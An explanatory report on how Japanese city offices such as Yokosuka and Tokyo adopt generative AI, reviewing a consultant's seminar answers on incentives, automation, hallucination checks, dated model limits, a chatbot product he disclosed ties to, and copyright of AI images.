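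Pay may still be the stronger incentive, but it is hard to decide what to reward. If a city rewards employees for how often they use AI, they can raise their count with trivial requests. Rewarding the time saved would make more sense, but Yokosuka had only a rough estimate of that for the whole city, and savings by each employee would be harder to measure.

Two years later, large companies were still working on this. *「AIをどう導入するか」から「AIを前提に組織をどう設計し直すか」へ* (Noishi, 2026) described a new committee, with members from Mercari, SoftBank and elsewhere, that planned trials from November 2026 to January 2027. Appraisal systems that reflect AI use were one possible subject. Noishi, a consultant, sits on the committee. The city of Amagasaki took a milder approach in its *あまがさきAI利活用アクションプラン* (2026). It wants every section to use AI actively, which puts pressure on managers without affecting individual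 salaries.

His second method has held up better. If a city office receives a complaint by email, an employee using an ordinary chatbot has to remember to open the chatbot, paste in the email, write a prompt and copy the answer back. An automatic system would have a draft reply ready when the employee opened the complaint.

Most offices don't work like this yet. In *76%が生成AIに"個人で"着手したのに、なぜ「組織の力」にならないのか* (2026), Noishi cites a survey by the software company Techtouch. Even in the kind of work where generative AI was best established, 71.5 per cent of use involved copying and pasting between separate screens, and only 20.6 per cent took place inside the system people worked in. Yokosuka came closer by putting ChatGPT into its messaging tool, but staff still had to decide to ask it something.

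### False output

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that read as smoothly as true ones. Fukatsu said the best way to deal with this is for users to supply the right source material themselves.

This works because a model asked about a city's childcare allowance with no document attached has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or about another city. If the prompt includes the current rules, the model can take the amounts from there. For research on other prefectures' policies, where the user has no document yet, he suggested having ChatGPT run several searches and collect the results with their sources visible.

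But a model can also misread a correct document or leave out an important condition, so someone has to compare the result with the source. Fukatsu's answer on hallucination omits this step. Yokosuka's rules for staff include it, warning that answers may be wrong and requiring a person to make the final decision. The Internal Affairs Ministry's revised AI guidebook for municipalities also calls for human checks and notes that different uses need different levels of accuracy. For example, a letter about someone's benefits has to be more accurate than a list of ideas for a summer festival.

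Another speaker in the same Tokyo series went further in August 2025, advising sorting tasks first by whether a mistake would break the law or harm people, and building a human check into those where it would (Tokyo Metropolitan Government, 2025). The speaker added that ten people rarely agree completely, so an office also has to decide what counts as a correct answer.

Fukatsu's advice on false output is in some tension with his advice on automation. He wants users to choose the right source material but also wants AI to run without any effort from them. An office can do both if someone selects the documents in advance and the system looks them up each time. However, people may not check a draft carefully if they put no effort into producing it.

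### Advice that has dated

Fukatsu told one questioner that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, could take only about 4,096 characters of input and became unstable beyond that. His figure was far too low. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4o has a context window of 128,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text, often about a character long in Japanese. The window has to hold both the prompt and the reply, and ChatGPT gave some users a smaller one, but the input limit was still much higher than he said. He may have been thinking of the first GPT-4o's maximum reply, which was 4,096 tokens.

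The questioner had seen conversations between two AIs turn into nonsense, and asked whether the subject of a debate had ever drifted without anyone noticing. Fukatsu said it had, and recommended resetting the chat. That advice holds despite the error, because a new chat removes old material that could distract the model, however large the context window is.

Another employee couldn't get reliable answers to problems with complex numbers, such as finding the angle of 1/(1 − j), where j is the square root of −1. (The answer is 45 degrees.) Fukatsu replied that generative AI was bad at pure calculation and suggested using the newest model and telling it to use Python. The model would then write a short program, and ordinary software would do the arithmetic. That was good advice in 2024, but current models solve problems like this easily without the instruction.

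He also suggested that people who struggle to write good prompts tell ChatGPT so, then ask it to improve their prompts and explain each change.

### miibo

Asked what to use to connect generative AI to something people can talk to, Fukatsu said that Dify, which the questioner had mentioned, was easy. He also recommended miibo as simple, and disclosed that he was its CSO and was praising his own product. He did not spell out the initials, which often stand for chief strategy officer but can mean other things.

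People can use miibo to build a chatbot without programming. They choose a language model, set up the bot, publish it on a service such as Slack or LINE, and improve it by studying the logs. The bot can also search documents that its owner provides, which is one way to follow his advice about source material. According to miibo's product guide (2025), the service opened in 2021 and had 10,000 accounts by September 2023. One example in the guide is a Tokyo letting agency that tested a bot for suggesting flats to customers around the clock.

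Fukatsu handled this fairly well, since he endorsed a rival first and disclosed his position in the same sentence as the recommendation. But he did not compare price, security or accuracy, and a government office would need all three comparisons before choosing.

### Images, copyright and regulation

A Tokyo employee asked whether new rules might restrict AI-generated images in material for the public, and what the effects would be. Fukatsu made no prediction about regulation, but thought such images were all right for the time being. He warned that trouble was likely if an anime character resembled an existing one or a person looked like a celebrity or actor.

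"For the time being" was a sensible qualification. Six months earlier, a government copyright subcommittee had set out its position in *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), but stressed that the document had no legal force and that it would revise its views as court cases accumulated and the technology changed.

On copyright, Fukatsu's warning to the employee covers only the risks of using what a model produces, which are the more relevant ones for a city that prints a poster. An explainer in *CISTEC Journal* (2025) separates these from the risks of training a model on other people's work. The resemblance to an actor concerns a person's rights over their own likeness more than copyright. In both cases, a city can follow his advice with little effort by having someone look for a resemblance before the poster is printed.

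One employee had asked AI for a simple icon of Tokyo in 2050, got something bizarrely complicated and suspected that copyright restrictions were the cause. Fukatsu thought the request was more likely at fault, and asked what a "simple" icon looks like and what sort of city Tokyo will be in 2050. He recommended books on composition and art terms to another employee who wanted to make better illustrations, because people have to be able to both describe and recognise a good picture.

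Nobody at the seminar submitted a written question about jobs, AI agents or the loss of human control over AI, and he didn't discuss these topics in his answers.
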